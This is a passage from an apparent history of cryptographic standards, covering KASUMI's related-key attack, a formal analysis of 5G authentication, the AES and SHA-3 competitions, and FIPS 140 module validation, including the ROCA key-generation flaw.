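For 3G, SAGE started from MISTY1, a block cipher that outsiders could already study. Mitsuru Matsui, who had discovered linear cryptanalysis, designed it in 1997. It later became an ISO standard, and NESSIE, a European project that evaluated ciphers, recommended it (Dunkelman and Keller, *Practical-time attacks against reduced variants of MISTY1*). SAGE's version, KASUMI, has eight rounds and a 128-bit key. GSM also adopted KASUMI, as A5/3.

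The designers wanted KASUMI to be faster than MISTY1 and easier to build into hardware. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Another Week, Another GSM Cipher Bites the Dust* (2010), one of their changes was to the key schedule, which derives each round's key from the main key. KASUMI's key schedule only rotates pieces of the key and XORs some of them with constants, so if two keys differ in a known way, their round keys do too.

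That helps in a related-key attack, where the attacker sees messages encrypted under several unknown keys and knows how the keys differ. Ordinary differential cryptanalysis uses only differences between messages. With related keys, the attacker can also use a difference between the keys to cancel a difference between the messages, so that whole rounds have no effect on it.

*A related-key rectangle attack on the full KASUMI* (Biham, Dunkelman and Keller, 2005) used related keys to break all eight rounds faster than trying every key, but the attack was far from practical. *A Practical-Time Attack on the A5/3 Cryptosystem Used in Third Generation GSM* (Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, 2010) describes an attack fast enough to run in practice. It combines short differential paths through different parts of the cipher into a pattern that covers seven of the eight rounds. The pattern appears with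 probability 2⁻¹⁴, or about once in 16,000 tries, which is very often for a cipher with 64-bit blocks. Analysing the remaining round then gives the complete key.

The attack did not work on MISTY1, the published design that the standards process had adjusted for speed. Dunkelman and colleagues concluded that the changes had produced a much weaker cipher. IBM's private changes to DES, by contrast, had made that cipher stronger.

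The related-key attack on KASUMI did not put mobile calls in immediate danger, because phones don't use related keys. For each login, the SIM card puts its long-term secret and a random number from the network through a one-way function to produce the session key, so an eavesdropper has no practical way to make two session keys differ in a chosen pattern. An attacker who wanted to read A5/3 traffic on a GSM network would have done better to force the phone to fall back to A5/1. But the attack meant that KASUMI was safe only as long as the surrounding protocol kept its keys unrelated, a condition MISTY1 did not need to resist it. Instead of KASUMI, 4G and 5G networks use AES and two stream ciphers, SNOW 3G and ZUC.

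### A formal analysis of 5G authentication

By then the protocols around the ciphers had become a larger concern. A 5G connection involves three parties: the phone with its SIM card, the home network that issued the SIM, and the serving network whose base station is nearby. When the customer is roaming, the two networks belong to different companies. The 5G Authentication and Key Agreement protocol (5G AKA) is meant to let each party verify that the others are genuine, and to give the phone and the serving network a fresh session key.

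3GPP had checked an ancestor of this protocol by hand in 2001. That proof assumed that a counter kept by both the SIM and the home network always stayed synchronised, and it left out the procedure for correcting the counter. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) modelled the whole protocol, including the counter and the correction procedure, using Tamarin, a program that researchers had already applied to TLS. Tamarin treats the cryptography as unbreakable and gives the attacker control of the radio link. It searches backwards from a failure, such as an attacker knowing the session key, for any sequence of messages that could lead to it. If no such sequence exists for any number of sessions, Tamarin has proved that the failure cannot happen in this model.

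Before running Tamarin, the team had to read 722 pages across four 3GPP documents to work out what the protocol was meant to achieve. Their model was about 500 lines long. Tamarin could not complete the proofs unaided, so the team spent several months writing strategies to guide it. After that, checking all 124 statements took about five hours. *It Takes a Village* (2025), which looks back on the project, adds that 5G specialists helped the team.

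The standard omitted some of the most important goals. It never required the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, although the protocol's purpose is to produce one. It also did not clearly require a new key for every session, and if a key can recur, an attacker may be able to replay old traffic.

One of the flaws they found came from a recent change. The home network sends the session key to the serving network first and the customer's permanent identity in a later message, whereas drafts before March 2018 sent the two together. 3GPP seems to have separated them so that a dishonest serving network could not learn an identity before the customer had actually connected. But if two logins run at the same time, nothing in the protocol itself ties each identity to the right key, and one customer could end up paying for another's calls. The flaw disappears if the link between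 the networks keeps each session's messages together. Basin and colleagues thought real networks probably needed such links anyway, but the standard did not require them.

A fake serving network could also complete the login, though it would not learn the key. The phone could detect this only when it later tried to use the key, and the standard left that check to whatever procedure came next. The researchers proposed adding the serving network's name to the data that the home network authenticates, and proved with Tamarin that this would fix the problem.

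The privacy results were mixed. Earlier generations sent the customer's permanent identity unencrypted, and police and criminals used fake base stations to collect it. 5G phones encrypt it, and analysis with Tamarin confirmed that it stays secret even from an attacker who transmits as well as listens. But such an attacker can still track someone by recording a login challenge sent to the target's phone and later replaying it to the phones nearby. The target's phone reports a synchronisation failure, because the challenge was meant for it but is out of date. Any other phone reports that the challenge is not valid for it, so the attacker can tell from the error messages whether the target is there.

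Other researchers had described a version of this attack on 3G in 2012. 3GPP's requirements covered only attackers who listen without transmitting, so the protocol met its stated goal. Basin and colleagues considered that goal too weak, since people had already built fake 4G base stations from free software and ordinary hardware. They warned that a fix would require substantial changes to the protocol. Seven years later, *It Takes a Village* still described 5G AKA as vulnerable to the replay attack.

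### 256-bit keys and the quantum threat

3GPP's newest algorithms have 256-bit keys. SA3 asked SAGE for them so that 5G would stay secure against future quantum computers, which could in theory search for a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps. The three sets of radio algorithms are based on AES-256, ZUC-256 and a new stream cipher called SNOW 5G. SAGE also designed MILENAGE-256, a new example set for authentication, in two versions, one that is faster and one that lets manufacturers reuse their existing AES circuits. According to ETSI, both have proofs that an attacker could query them almost 2¹²⁸ times without learning anything about the long-term key.

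Export rules still affected how the designs were published. ETSI is based in France, and for years the GSMA published some of SAGE's algorithms from Britain instead. 3GPP's *Specification #: 35.243* shows that the AES-256 set was first approved in March 2024. In May 2026 John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson announced that 3GPP had published the specifications for all three sets (*3GPP Publishes Specifications for New High-Performance 256-Bit Algorithms*). He reported that France had now adopted an international exemption for mass-market products, and that 3GPP and ETSI planned to publish more of the older specifications.

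Most of the design had been public before that, and outsiders had reviewed it, which did not happen with GEA-1 in 1998. The new algorithms detect tampering with a method called GCM-SST, which Preuß Mattsson had presented to the CFRG and NIST. One reviewer noticed that GCM-SST loses its advantage over the existing method if the protocol does not block replayed messages. Other researchers then proved how much security it gives with one key and with many.

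Longer cipher keys do not protect customers' identities in 5G from a quantum computer. Phones encrypt each customer's permanent identity with the home network's public key, and 3GPP's standard schemes for this rely on a form of Diffie–Hellman. Someone who records those messages today could uncover the identities once a large enough quantum computer exists. 6G, the next generation, will therefore need a post-quantum scheme for encrypting identities as well as the 256-bit ciphers.

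## The AES and SHA-3 competitions, 1997 to 2015

### Opening the process

In the mid-1990s NIST needed a replacement for DES, but many cryptographers and companies no longer trusted the US government to supply one. In April 1993 the government had announced SKIPJACK, a secret cipher with an 80-bit key that would run only inside a tamper-resistant device called the Clipper Chip. A key escrow system would let officials with a court order recover the keys. Five outside experts examined SKIPJACK and saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but they changed few minds. Vendors expected foreign customers to refuse such products. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the escrow protocol.

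Smid (2021) led NIST's search for a new cipher and describes it in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. He concluded that outsiders would probably reject another algorithm the government had designed and evaluated by itself. Triple DES was available as a fallback, but it was slow and kept DES's 64-bit blocks. With blocks that short, repeats become likely after about 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes, and a repeat can reveal information about the messages.

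On 2 January 1997 NIST announced that it would develop an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Before asking for designs, it published draft requirements and evaluation criteria for comment. At a workshop in April, 73 participants discussed the draft and agreed that 128-bit and 256-bit keys should be mandatory. Key length had been the most contentious decision about DES, and this time the government did not make it. Few academics came to NIST's campus in Maryland, so NIST held its later meetings alongside research conferences that cryptographers already attended.

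The NSA posed a harder problem. If it entered a cipher and won, people might think the contest had been a sham, but it chose not to enter. NIST also wanted the NSA's help with the analysis, and if the NSA reported a classified weakness, NIST would have to reject a candidate without saying why. Officials from the two agencies discussed this and found no good solution, so NIST went ahead and hoped it would not happen, and according to Smid it never did.

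### Fifteen candidates and the attacks on them

NIST issued the formal call for AES entries in September 1997. Each entry had to be a block cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Designers had to supply a complete specification, working software and their own analysis of known attacks, and agree to let anyone use the design without royalties if it won. NIST had no money to pay for outside research. Designers stood to gain the honour of winning, and other researchers could publish papers on the entries.

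By the June 1998 deadline, NIST had received 21 AES submissions, six of them incomplete. The other 15 came from twelve countries and included designs from IBM, Deutsche Telekom and Japan's NTT. Two hundred people attended the first conference, in California that August, where the teams presented their ciphers and audience members proposed attacks on the spot. Several of the world's best cryptanalysts had entered their own designs, which gave them a reason to break the others.

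*Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, by Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues at NIST (1999), lists major attacks on five of the 15 candidates. The attack on Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA needed 2³³ known messages and 2⁹⁷ steps, about two billion times fewer steps than trying every 128-bit key. The attack on LOKI97, the latest in a family of ciphers dating to 1989, needed about 2⁵⁶ messages. NIST checked both results. In the Hasty Pudding Cipher, one key in 256 had about a billion equivalents, keys that encrypt every message identically. NIST confirmed this with statistical tests.

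The attacks on MAGENTA and LOKI97 were impractical in 1999, but they showed that the two designs gave far less security than their key lengths suggested, before anyone had built either cipher into products. The flaws came out within months, whereas the weakness in GEA-1, a secret ETSI design also from 1998, took 23 years.

The French entry, DFC, came with a mathematical proof of security against certain attacks. Other researchers then broke a six-round version of DFC using differential attacks outside the proof's model. DFC's designers conceded that provable security was "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it added something to a new design.

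At the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, NIST asked attendees on a feedback sheet which candidates should go forward. Rijndael received 77 votes in favour and one against, RC6 79 and six, Twofish 64 and three, MARS 58 and six, and Serpent 52 and seven. The next cipher, E2, had 27 in favour and 13 against, while LOKI97 and FROG each had one in favour and 86 against. NIST treated the votes as unofficial feedback. In August it chose the five ciphers with the most votes in favour as finalists, after eliminating candidates first on security and then on speed, memory use and flexibility.

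### Comparing ciphers that nobody has broken

No one had an attack on any of the five finalists, so NIST compared their security margins. The security margin is how far the number of rounds in the full cipher exceeds the number that a secure version seems to need. If ten rounds are enough and the designers specify twelve, the margin is 20 percent. Nobody knows the true minimum, but cryptanalysts usually begin by attacking versions with fewer rounds, so a common substitute is the largest number of rounds that anyone has broken.

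*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, by Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), gives the number of rounds that researchers had attacked by the end of the competition. The margins in the last column follow from those numbers.

| Cipher | Rounds specified | Most rounds attacked | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 256% |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 167% |
| MARS | 32 | 21 | 52% |
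| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | 43% |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | 33% |

These percentages are less exact than they look. MARS has 16 core rounds inside a wrapper of simpler ones, and its margin ranges from 45 to 220 percent depending on how the wrapper is counted. The attack on seven rounds of Rijndael needed the encryption of nearly every possible 128-bit block, which no attacker could collect. A round of Rijndael or Serpent also changes the whole block, whereas the other three ciphers need two rounds to do the equivalent. The measure also penalises simple designs, because they attract more attacks in a short contest. NIST therefore gave no official figure and described the margins of MARS, Serpent and Twofish as high and those of Rijndael and RC6 as adequate.

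### Why NIST chose Rijndael

Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed Rijndael. It arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table (the S-box), shifts the rows by different distances, mixes the four bytes in each column and XORs the result with key material. The last round leaves out the column mixing. Longer keys get more rounds, with 12 for 192 bits and 14 for 256.

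The AES S-box comes from a short published formula, so anyone can recompute it and confirm that it contains no unexplained numbers. The designers added that anyone who still suspected a trapdoor could replace the S-box. By contrast, IBM and the NSA had kept the reasons for the DES tables secret for almost two decades. Some critics worried that the AES formula was too tidy and that its algebra might one day help an attacker.

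Much of the third conference, in New York in April 2000, dealt with speed in hardware. In one study of custom chips, Rijndael processed more than twice as much data per second as any other finalist. Another study tested versions of the ciphers protected against attackers who measure a smart card's power use, and Rijndael ran almost three times as fast as its nearest competitor. Serpent did very well in some hardware designs but was generally the slowest of the five finalists in software.

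On a panel, the finalists' designers each had to name a favourite cipher other than their own. Rijmen picked RC6, and the other four picked Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds. NIST decided against adding rounds to any finalist because commenters disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers, the speed measurements would have had to be repeated or estimated, and Daemen and Rijmen considered Rijndael's security margin sufficient.

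NIST also had to decide whether to pick more than one cipher. A second would be ready if someone broke the first, but vendors replied that customers would expect every product to include both, which would raise costs and expose vendors to more patent claims. Most conference attendees voted for a single winner by a show of hands. NIST agreed, noting that Triple DES would remain available for some time. It also rejected a scoring system because people could not agree on how to weight the criteria.

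On 2 October 2000 NIST announced that it had chosen Rijndael. In a presentation on the decision, NIST said that all five finalists seemed secure enough and that Rijndael offered the best overall combination of security, performance, efficiency and flexibility. NIST thought Serpent had a higher security margin, so Rijndael's speed on many kinds of device must have weighed heavily. A rumour had circulated in Europe that NIST would choose IBM's MARS to favour an American company, so the choice of a Belgian design made the contest look fairer.

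NIST released a draft standard in February 2001 and gave the public 90 days to comment. According to NIST, the final version, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 197, appeared on 26 November 2001, almost five years after the first announcement.

A decade later, Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the first attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that was faster than trying every key. It was about four times faster, which made no practical difference.

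### What AES was worth

Laboratories validated the first AES product within four months. New AES validations rose from 45 in 2002 to 1,057 in 2018, whereas DES had fewer than 700 in 30 years. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information, including top secret material with 192- or 256-bit keys. NIST had intended the competition to produce a cipher only for sensitive unclassified data.

NIST later commissioned a study of the financial benefits of AES. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) surveyed organisations that bought or built encryption systems and asked what they would have done without AES. The benefits were mainly costs the respondents had avoided. For the 74 organisations whose answers the economists could convert directly into money, the benefits came to 29 times what NIST had spent. An estimate for all 169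 respondents raised the ratio to 70, and an extrapolation to whole sectors of the US economy raised it to 1,976, with a net benefit of about $250 billion.

The last step therefore multiplied the benefits by about 28, so the headline figure depends on whether the 169 organisations that chose to answer a difficult survey were typical of their sectors. NIST presented the ratio of 1,976 as an estimate for the whole economy, although the economists had included only sectors with more than ten respondents. The result also depends on what would have happened without AES. Bruce Schneier, who had worked on Twofish, doubted that the benefits ran into billions, because he thought cryptographers would have come up with alternatives (comment in LinuxSecurity's *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*). The lowest of the three ratios is the most credible, and it still shows that the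 competition was a good investment.

### The hash function scare

Three years after FIPS 197, NIST faced a problem with hash functions. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented collisions, which are pairs of inputs with the same hash value, for MD5 and several related functions. In 2005 they described a method for finding a collision in SHA-1, a NIST standard, in about 2⁶⁹ steps. Finding one in a 160-bit hash function like SHA-1 should take about 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 2,000 times as many.

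Digital signatures all over the internet used SHA-1. Its designated successors, the SHA-2 functions, had longer outputs but came from the same line of designs. If Wang's methods had turned out to extend to SHA-2, NIST would have had nothing to replace SHA-2 with. NIST therefore opened a second competition on 2 November 2007, for a function to be called SHA-3, with a procedure based on the one it had used for AES.

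Bernstein (2014), in *Cryptographic competitions*, counts 64 submissions from 200 cryptographers for SHA-3, compared with 15 from 50 for AES. NIST accepted 51 of the 64 into the first round, cut these to 14 in 2009 and to five in 2010, and announced Keccak as the winner on 2 October 2012. Daemen, who co-designed Rijndael, was on the winning team.

In the meantime, researchers had broken only versions of SHA-2 with fewer steps, so NIST no longer needed a replacement and instead wanted a backup in case SHA-2 was broken later. Keccak worked on entirely different principles, so a new attack on SHA-2 would probably not affect it. It was also very fast in hardware. NIST acknowledged that Keccak had received less analysis than three of the other finalists.

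### How Keccak works

Keccak uses a sponge construction, which absorbs a message of any length and then squeezes out a hash value. Its working memory, called the state, is 1,600 bits long. The first r bits are the rate and the remaining c bits are the capacity.

1. Set the whole state to zero, add padding to the message and cut it into blocks of r bits.
2. XOR the first block into the rate bits.
3. Scramble all 1,600 bits with a fixed, public and reversible procedure called the permutation.
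4. Repeat the last two steps for each remaining block.
5. Read the hash value from the rate bits.

The attacker can choose what goes into the rate bits but cannot directly control the c capacity bits. If two different messages leave the same capacity bits, the attacker can add one more block to each message to cancel the difference in their rate bits. The two states are then identical, and so are the hash values. By the birthday bound, finding two such messages takes about 2^(c/2) attempts.

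The capacity also limits preimage security, the difficulty of finding an input that gives a particular hash value. Because the permutation is reversible, an attacker can search forwards from the starting state and backwards from the target until the two searches match in the capacity bits. This again takes about 2^(c/2) attempts. For an ideal hash function with an n-bit output, finding a preimage takes about 2ⁿ attempts and finding a collision takes about 2^(n/2). A sponge's resistance to each attack is limited by its capacity or its output length, whichever gives the lower number of attempts.

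A larger capacity therefore gives more security but leaves room for less of the message in each block. NIST's call had asked for a 512-bit hash function with a preimage security of 2⁵¹², and Keccak could reach that only with a capacity of 1,024 bits. Halving the capacity has these effects:

| 512-bit hash value | Capacity 1,024 | Capacity 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Message bits per block | 576 | 1,088 |
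| Permutations for one million bytes | 13,889 | 7,353 |
| Attempts to find a collision | 2²⁵⁶ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| Attempts to find a preimage | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁵⁶ |

The smaller capacity makes hashing a long message almost 1.9 times as fast without reducing collision security. It greatly reduces preimage security in theory, but an attack would still take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is far beyond any conceivable computer.

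### The dispute over capacity

In 2013 NIST announced a plan to give every version of SHA-3 a capacity that provided the same security against preimages as against collisions. John Kelsey of NIST presented the plan at a research conference in August. A few weeks later, newspapers reported from leaked documents that the NSA had worked to weaken cryptographic standards, and the planned change began to look like an attempt to weaken SHA-3.

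Some objections did not depend on suspicion of the NSA. Cryptographers had spent years analysing the submitted versions of Keccak, and NIST proposed changing the design after the contest had ended. Engineers also expected to be able to replace SHA-2 with SHA-3 without losing any kind of security, but the preimage security of the 256-bit version would have fallen from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸. An attack requiring 2¹²⁸ operations is still infeasible, but the lower figure leaves less room for improvements in attacks.

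Keccak's designers defended the plan. They pointed out that the permutation, the part cryptanalysts had mainly studied, would stay the same, and that the original submission had described the capacity as adjustable by users. They had the better technical case, at least for the 512-bit version. But many people who relied on the standard could not judge that argument, and they had just read that the NSA interfered with standards. In November 2013 NIST gave in and restored the original capacities.

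FIPS 202, published in August 2015, contains four hash functions with these capacities and two functions with outputs of any length, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, whose capacities are 256 and 512 bits. Apart from a few padding bits, SHAKE256 with a 512-bit output is the faster function that critics had rejected two years earlier as a late change to the function they had been promised. People could accept it as an additional choice under another name.

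### Why SHA-3 spread slowly

SHA-3 was less urgently needed than AES, which had replaced a cipher that anyone with $210,000 could break. SHA-2 still worked and NIST continued to approve it, so nobody faced a deadline to adopt SHA-3. Many organisations were still moving from SHA-1 to SHA-2, and companies that had just paid for that change had little reason to pay for another.

Speed did not encourage adoption of SHA-3 either. Keccak was fast in dedicated hardware, but SHA-3 was often slower than SHA-2 on ordinary processors, partly because of the large capacities that NIST had restored. The gap widened when chip makers added special instructions for SHA-256, the most common version of SHA-2. SHA-3 has since gained many users indirectly, because the main post-quantum schemes that NIST standardised in 2024 use it internally.

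The competition was still worthwhile, because a backup is worth having even if it is never needed. But a backup that few products contain would take years to deploy in an emergency.

### What competitions can get wrong

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has made the most detailed case that competitions create security risks of their own, though he does not oppose them. He organised CAESAR, a competition that began in 2013 and selected ciphers that both encrypt messages and detect tampering, and he says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition. He objects that cryptographers blame each failure on the algorithm and seldom examine the process that selected it.

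Nechvatal and colleagues wrongly stated in both of their AES reports that table lookups were "not vulnerable to timing attacks", as Rijndael's designers had also claimed. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so it looks up a table entry faster if the entry is already there. In the first round of AES, the position in the table is a byte of the message XORed with a byte of the key. The time encryption takes can therefore reveal the key. In 2005 Bernstein recovered a complete AES key from a server by measuring its response times.

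Extra rounds do not prevent this, because the leak begins in the first one. Programmers can avoid it by writing AES without tables, and many newer processors have instructions that carry out AES rounds in hardware. On slower devices without those instructions, programmers still have to choose between speed and safety. The mistake may also have affected the contest, because NIST counted Rijndael's resistance to such attacks in its favour, while the fastest Serpent software used no table lookups.

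A second complaint concerns the pressure for speed. Serpent had a much larger security margin than Rijndael, and NIST objected only to its performance. Designers in later contests learned that a cautious number of rounds could lose them the competition. The speed figures were also unreliable. Biham, one of Serpent's designers, reported that a Pentium processor needed 1,276 cycles to encrypt a block with Rijndael and 1,800 with Serpent. Better programmers brought these down to 320 and 800. Rijndael was faster both times, but the early figures depended as much on the programmers' skill as on the ciphers. NIST left out some of the fastest Serpent software because finding it had taken 1,000 hours of computer time, a trivial amount for a cipher that might be used worldwide.

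In Bernstein's view, NIST made the opposite error with SHA-3 by asking for preimage security of 2⁵¹², which pushed designers towards a slower function without protecting anyone from a real attack. A slow standard can harm security if people respond by using something weaker or nothing at all. The capacity dispute shows that a poor requirement is hard to correct once the contest is over, which is a good reason to open the criteria for comment at the start, as NIST did for AES.

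Bernstein also doubts that competitions leave enough time for analysis. They attract cryptanalysts but also give them dozens of new designs to study. The European NESSIE project warned NIST that researchers had put very limited effort into the five AES finalists, compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on DES. Researchers broke F-FCSR, one of the eight ciphers selected in the European eSTREAM competition, within months of its selection.

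Bernstein uses made-up numbers to illustrate the risk that a competition will choose a design that is later broken. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 designs, break 100 of them within three years and break another ten in the following twelve years. If a competition picks at random from the 900 that survive the first three years, the winner has at least a 10 in 900 chance, or 1.1 percent, of being broken later. Nobody has collected the real numbers, but Bernstein notes that cryptographers worry about far less likely events. The risk would be higher if fast designs tend to be weaker and competitions tend to choose fast ones.

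Attackers may also find a weakness before the public does. The Flame malware used MD5 collisions from 2010 or earlier, and researchers who examined it after its discovery in 2012 found that it relied on an unpublished variant of the known attack.

But the calculation applies to any new cipher, and a standards committee working in private does nothing to lower the odds. Such a committee usually has fewer analysts, and nobody outside can check its conclusions. In the AES competition, public attacks eliminated weak designs from experienced teams within a year, and the winner's designers had to explain every table. Bernstein himself writes that the contest greatly improved researchers' understanding of block ciphers and their confidence in some of them. The contest also changed other institutions. ISO had once decided that cryptographic algorithms were unsuitable for standards, but Smid reports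 that it now offers several.

Most of Bernstein's remedies would change the competition but keep it public. Organisers could set fewer goals and target devices, so that analysts concentrate on the same questions, and could extend the schedule until new attacks stop appearing. They could also listen to experts who see a dangerous structure in a design but have not yet found an attack that exploits it. In CAESAR, Bernstein required every team to explain how someone could have hidden a weakness in its cipher and to declare that it had not hidden one. A dishonest team could lie in the declaration, but would find it harder to justify every design choice convincingly to a committee of rival designers.

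## How standards become compulsory and products are tested, 1994 to 2026

### Rules for buyers

The AES and SHA-3 competitions produced good designs, but publishing the winners did not oblige anyone to use them. The law that makes NIST's federal standards (FIPS) compulsory applies to agencies, not the companies that supply them, so it affects products through what agencies buy.

An agency therefore needs a way to tell whether a product follows the standards. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each government office once had to assess encryption products itself, without common requirements. FIPS 140-1, issued in 1994, set requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the cryptography inside a product, such as the chip on a smart card or a program library. In July 1995 NIST and its Canadian counterpart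 announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) to check modules against FIPS 140.

A 2002 law requires federal agencies to use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were unencrypted. An agency can therefore break the rule by using sound AES software that nobody has submitted for testing.

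No company has to submit a module for validation, but one that doesn't gives up most of the federal market. By June 2011, more than 350 vendors had developed validated modules, according to NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. A single module may be inside hundreds of products, which means many private customers also use cryptography that was tested to meet government requirements.

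Other organisations have copied the requirement. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison warns defence contractors that an outdated certificate will weaken their case in a security audit, though Allison's employer sells them Linux software. HCAI, a California state health agency, repeats NIST's statement that unvalidated cryptography gives no protection. Canada's government recommends that its departments use validated modules.

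Many standards spread without a government order because products have to work together. Large companies can also impose their own rules. In 2017 the main browsers stopped accepting website certificates signed using SHA-1, so site owners had to replace them or lose visitors. Card companies enforce their rules through contracts. In 2006 five of them, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council that writes security rules for businesses that handle card data. These rules require strong encryption when card numbers cross a public network.

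A browser maker can act much faster than a legislature. But two products can connect successfully even if one of them generates weak keys or stores them unsafely. FIPS 140 testing is meant to find such faults.

### The steps of a validation

The vendor hires a commercial laboratory that NIST's accreditation programme has approved. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

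1. The laboratory tests each algorithm by giving the module inputs for which the correct outputs are known. With the key 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f, for example, AES must turn the block 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff into one that begins 69c4e0d8. Some tests feed each output back in as the next input thousands of times.
2. It examines the entropy source, the part that supplies unpredictable bits for making keys.
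3. It checks the whole module against requirements in 11 areas by reading the documents, inspecting the source code and running the module. There are four security levels, and the higher ones require hardware that resists tampering.
4. The vendor corrects any faults, and the laboratory tests the module again.
5. Reviewers from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security read the laboratory's report and send back questions.
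6. NIST and its partner issue a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. NIST counters this with penalty points. A laboratory can receive five points for a report on a module in which reviewers find a security flaw, and if it reaches 12 points within two years, NIST's reviewers recommend suspending its accreditation.

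The module for the programming language Go shows how detailed the testing is. Geomys, the company that maintains the module, reports in *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025) that the laboratory asked for 300 million more samples from the entropy source. Geomys also says the algorithm certificate has 3,366 rows because it covers many algorithms on many combinations of hardware and operating system. The entry in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* lists the module at level 1, the lowest, with an expiry date of 12 November 2031.

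When a certificate expires, NIST moves it to a historical list. Agencies should not buy a module on that list for new systems, but they may keep using one they already have if they judge the risk acceptable. If NIST revokes a certificate, the module no longer counts as validated.

NIST also retires whole versions of the standard. FIPS 140-2 replaced FIPS 140-1 in 2001, and the CMVP began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3 validation in September 2020. On 21 September 2026 every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate became historical. The products kept working, but a vendor without a FIPS 140-3 certificate had no currently validated module to offer federal buyers.

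### What the tests catch

In 2002 the CMVP's director reported that 80 of 164 modules submitted had security flaws, in areas such as random number generation and key management (Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002)). Security flaws also appeared in 88 of 332 algorithm implementations. According to the laboratories' figures for 2011, 61 percent of modules had security flaws that vendors corrected during testing. NIST concluded that, without the programme, the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography.

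NIST was praising its own programme, and the figures do not separate minor flaws from disastrous ones. Some vendors may also have relied on the laboratory to find mistakes that they would otherwise have looked for themselves. But about half of the modules failed at first even though their vendors knew they would be tested, so modules that nobody tested were probably no better.

### ROCA

In the public-key scheme RSA, each public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. In 2017 researchers at CRoCS, a laboratory at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, announced that they could factor N for keys generated by a library from the chip maker Infineon. CRoCS's *ROCA* reports that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria, an international certification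 scheme, including identity cards and passports.

The usual way to find a large prime is to test random numbers until one turns out to be prime. Infineon's library saved time by constructing candidates of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where k and a are random and M is the product of the first few dozen primes, or the first 126 for a 2,048-bit key. None of those small primes can divide such a number, so fewer candidates fail. But each prime in a 2,048-bit key is 1,024 bits long, and M alone is 971 bits. The random values k and a together contribute only about 310 bits.

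The formula also leaves a pattern. A large random prime divided by 37 can leave any remainder from 1 to 36, but Infineon's primes leave only 1, 10 or 26, the only remainders that powers of 65537 can leave. Their product, N, has the same property, so anyone can recognise an Infineon key from N alone by repeating the check with other small primes.

To factor N, an attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder when p is divided by M. In 1996 Don Coppersmith, of IBM's DES team, published a method that can recover a whole prime from about half of the information in it. The remainder provides far more than half, so the attacker can leave some small primes out of M, which greatly reduces the number of guesses. On one processor core, the attack takes less than three months for a 1,024-bit key and up to about 140 years for a 2,048-bit key, according to cr.yp.to (2017). The guesses are independent,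 so a thousand cores could break a 2,048-bit key in at most 51 days.

Known-answer tests could not have revealed this. They work for AES because each combination of key and message has exactly one correct result. A key generator is supposed to produce a different result every time, so a tester can check only general properties. Infineon's numbers were prime and had the right length, and messages encrypted with the public key decrypted correctly with the private key. Fixing the random input would have helped only if every designer had to turn it into primes the same way, but NIST's standard described several methods.

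A laboratory could have found the pattern by generating many keys and studying the remainders, but it would have needed a reason to look. The CRoCS researchers had a reason because they were already comparing statistics on millions of keys from different cards and libraries.

### Queues and frozen code

Validation is slow, and NIST (2026) concedes that its reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases. A Red Hat encryption library was on the list of modules in process for at least 1,052 days, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It waited 341 days for a reviewer, and the first review took five days. The reviewers, the laboratory and the vendor then exchanged comments for 598 days, a stage called coordination. A SUSE library was on the list for at least 1,096 days, according to its sec-certs record.

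New cryptography waits in the same validation queue. OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses, added NIST's post-quantum schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that OpenSSL's certificate covering them came about 19 months later. Browsers were already using post-quantum key exchange by then. In December 2026, only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either scheme, so some organisations had a deadline for switching but no validated product that met their needs.

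Critics also object that the system discourages security fixes. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) stresses that a certificate applies to one exact version. A vendor that fixes a flaw creates a new version, which is not validated until reviewers approve it. Until then, customers must choose between certified code with a known flaw and repaired code that officially provides no protection.

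This is the most serious complaint about the programme, because the rule can make an agency less secure. The CMVP has a separate route for modules with published vulnerabilities, but that route still requires a submission and a review. Nobody has published figures on how often agencies delay a fix because of the rule.

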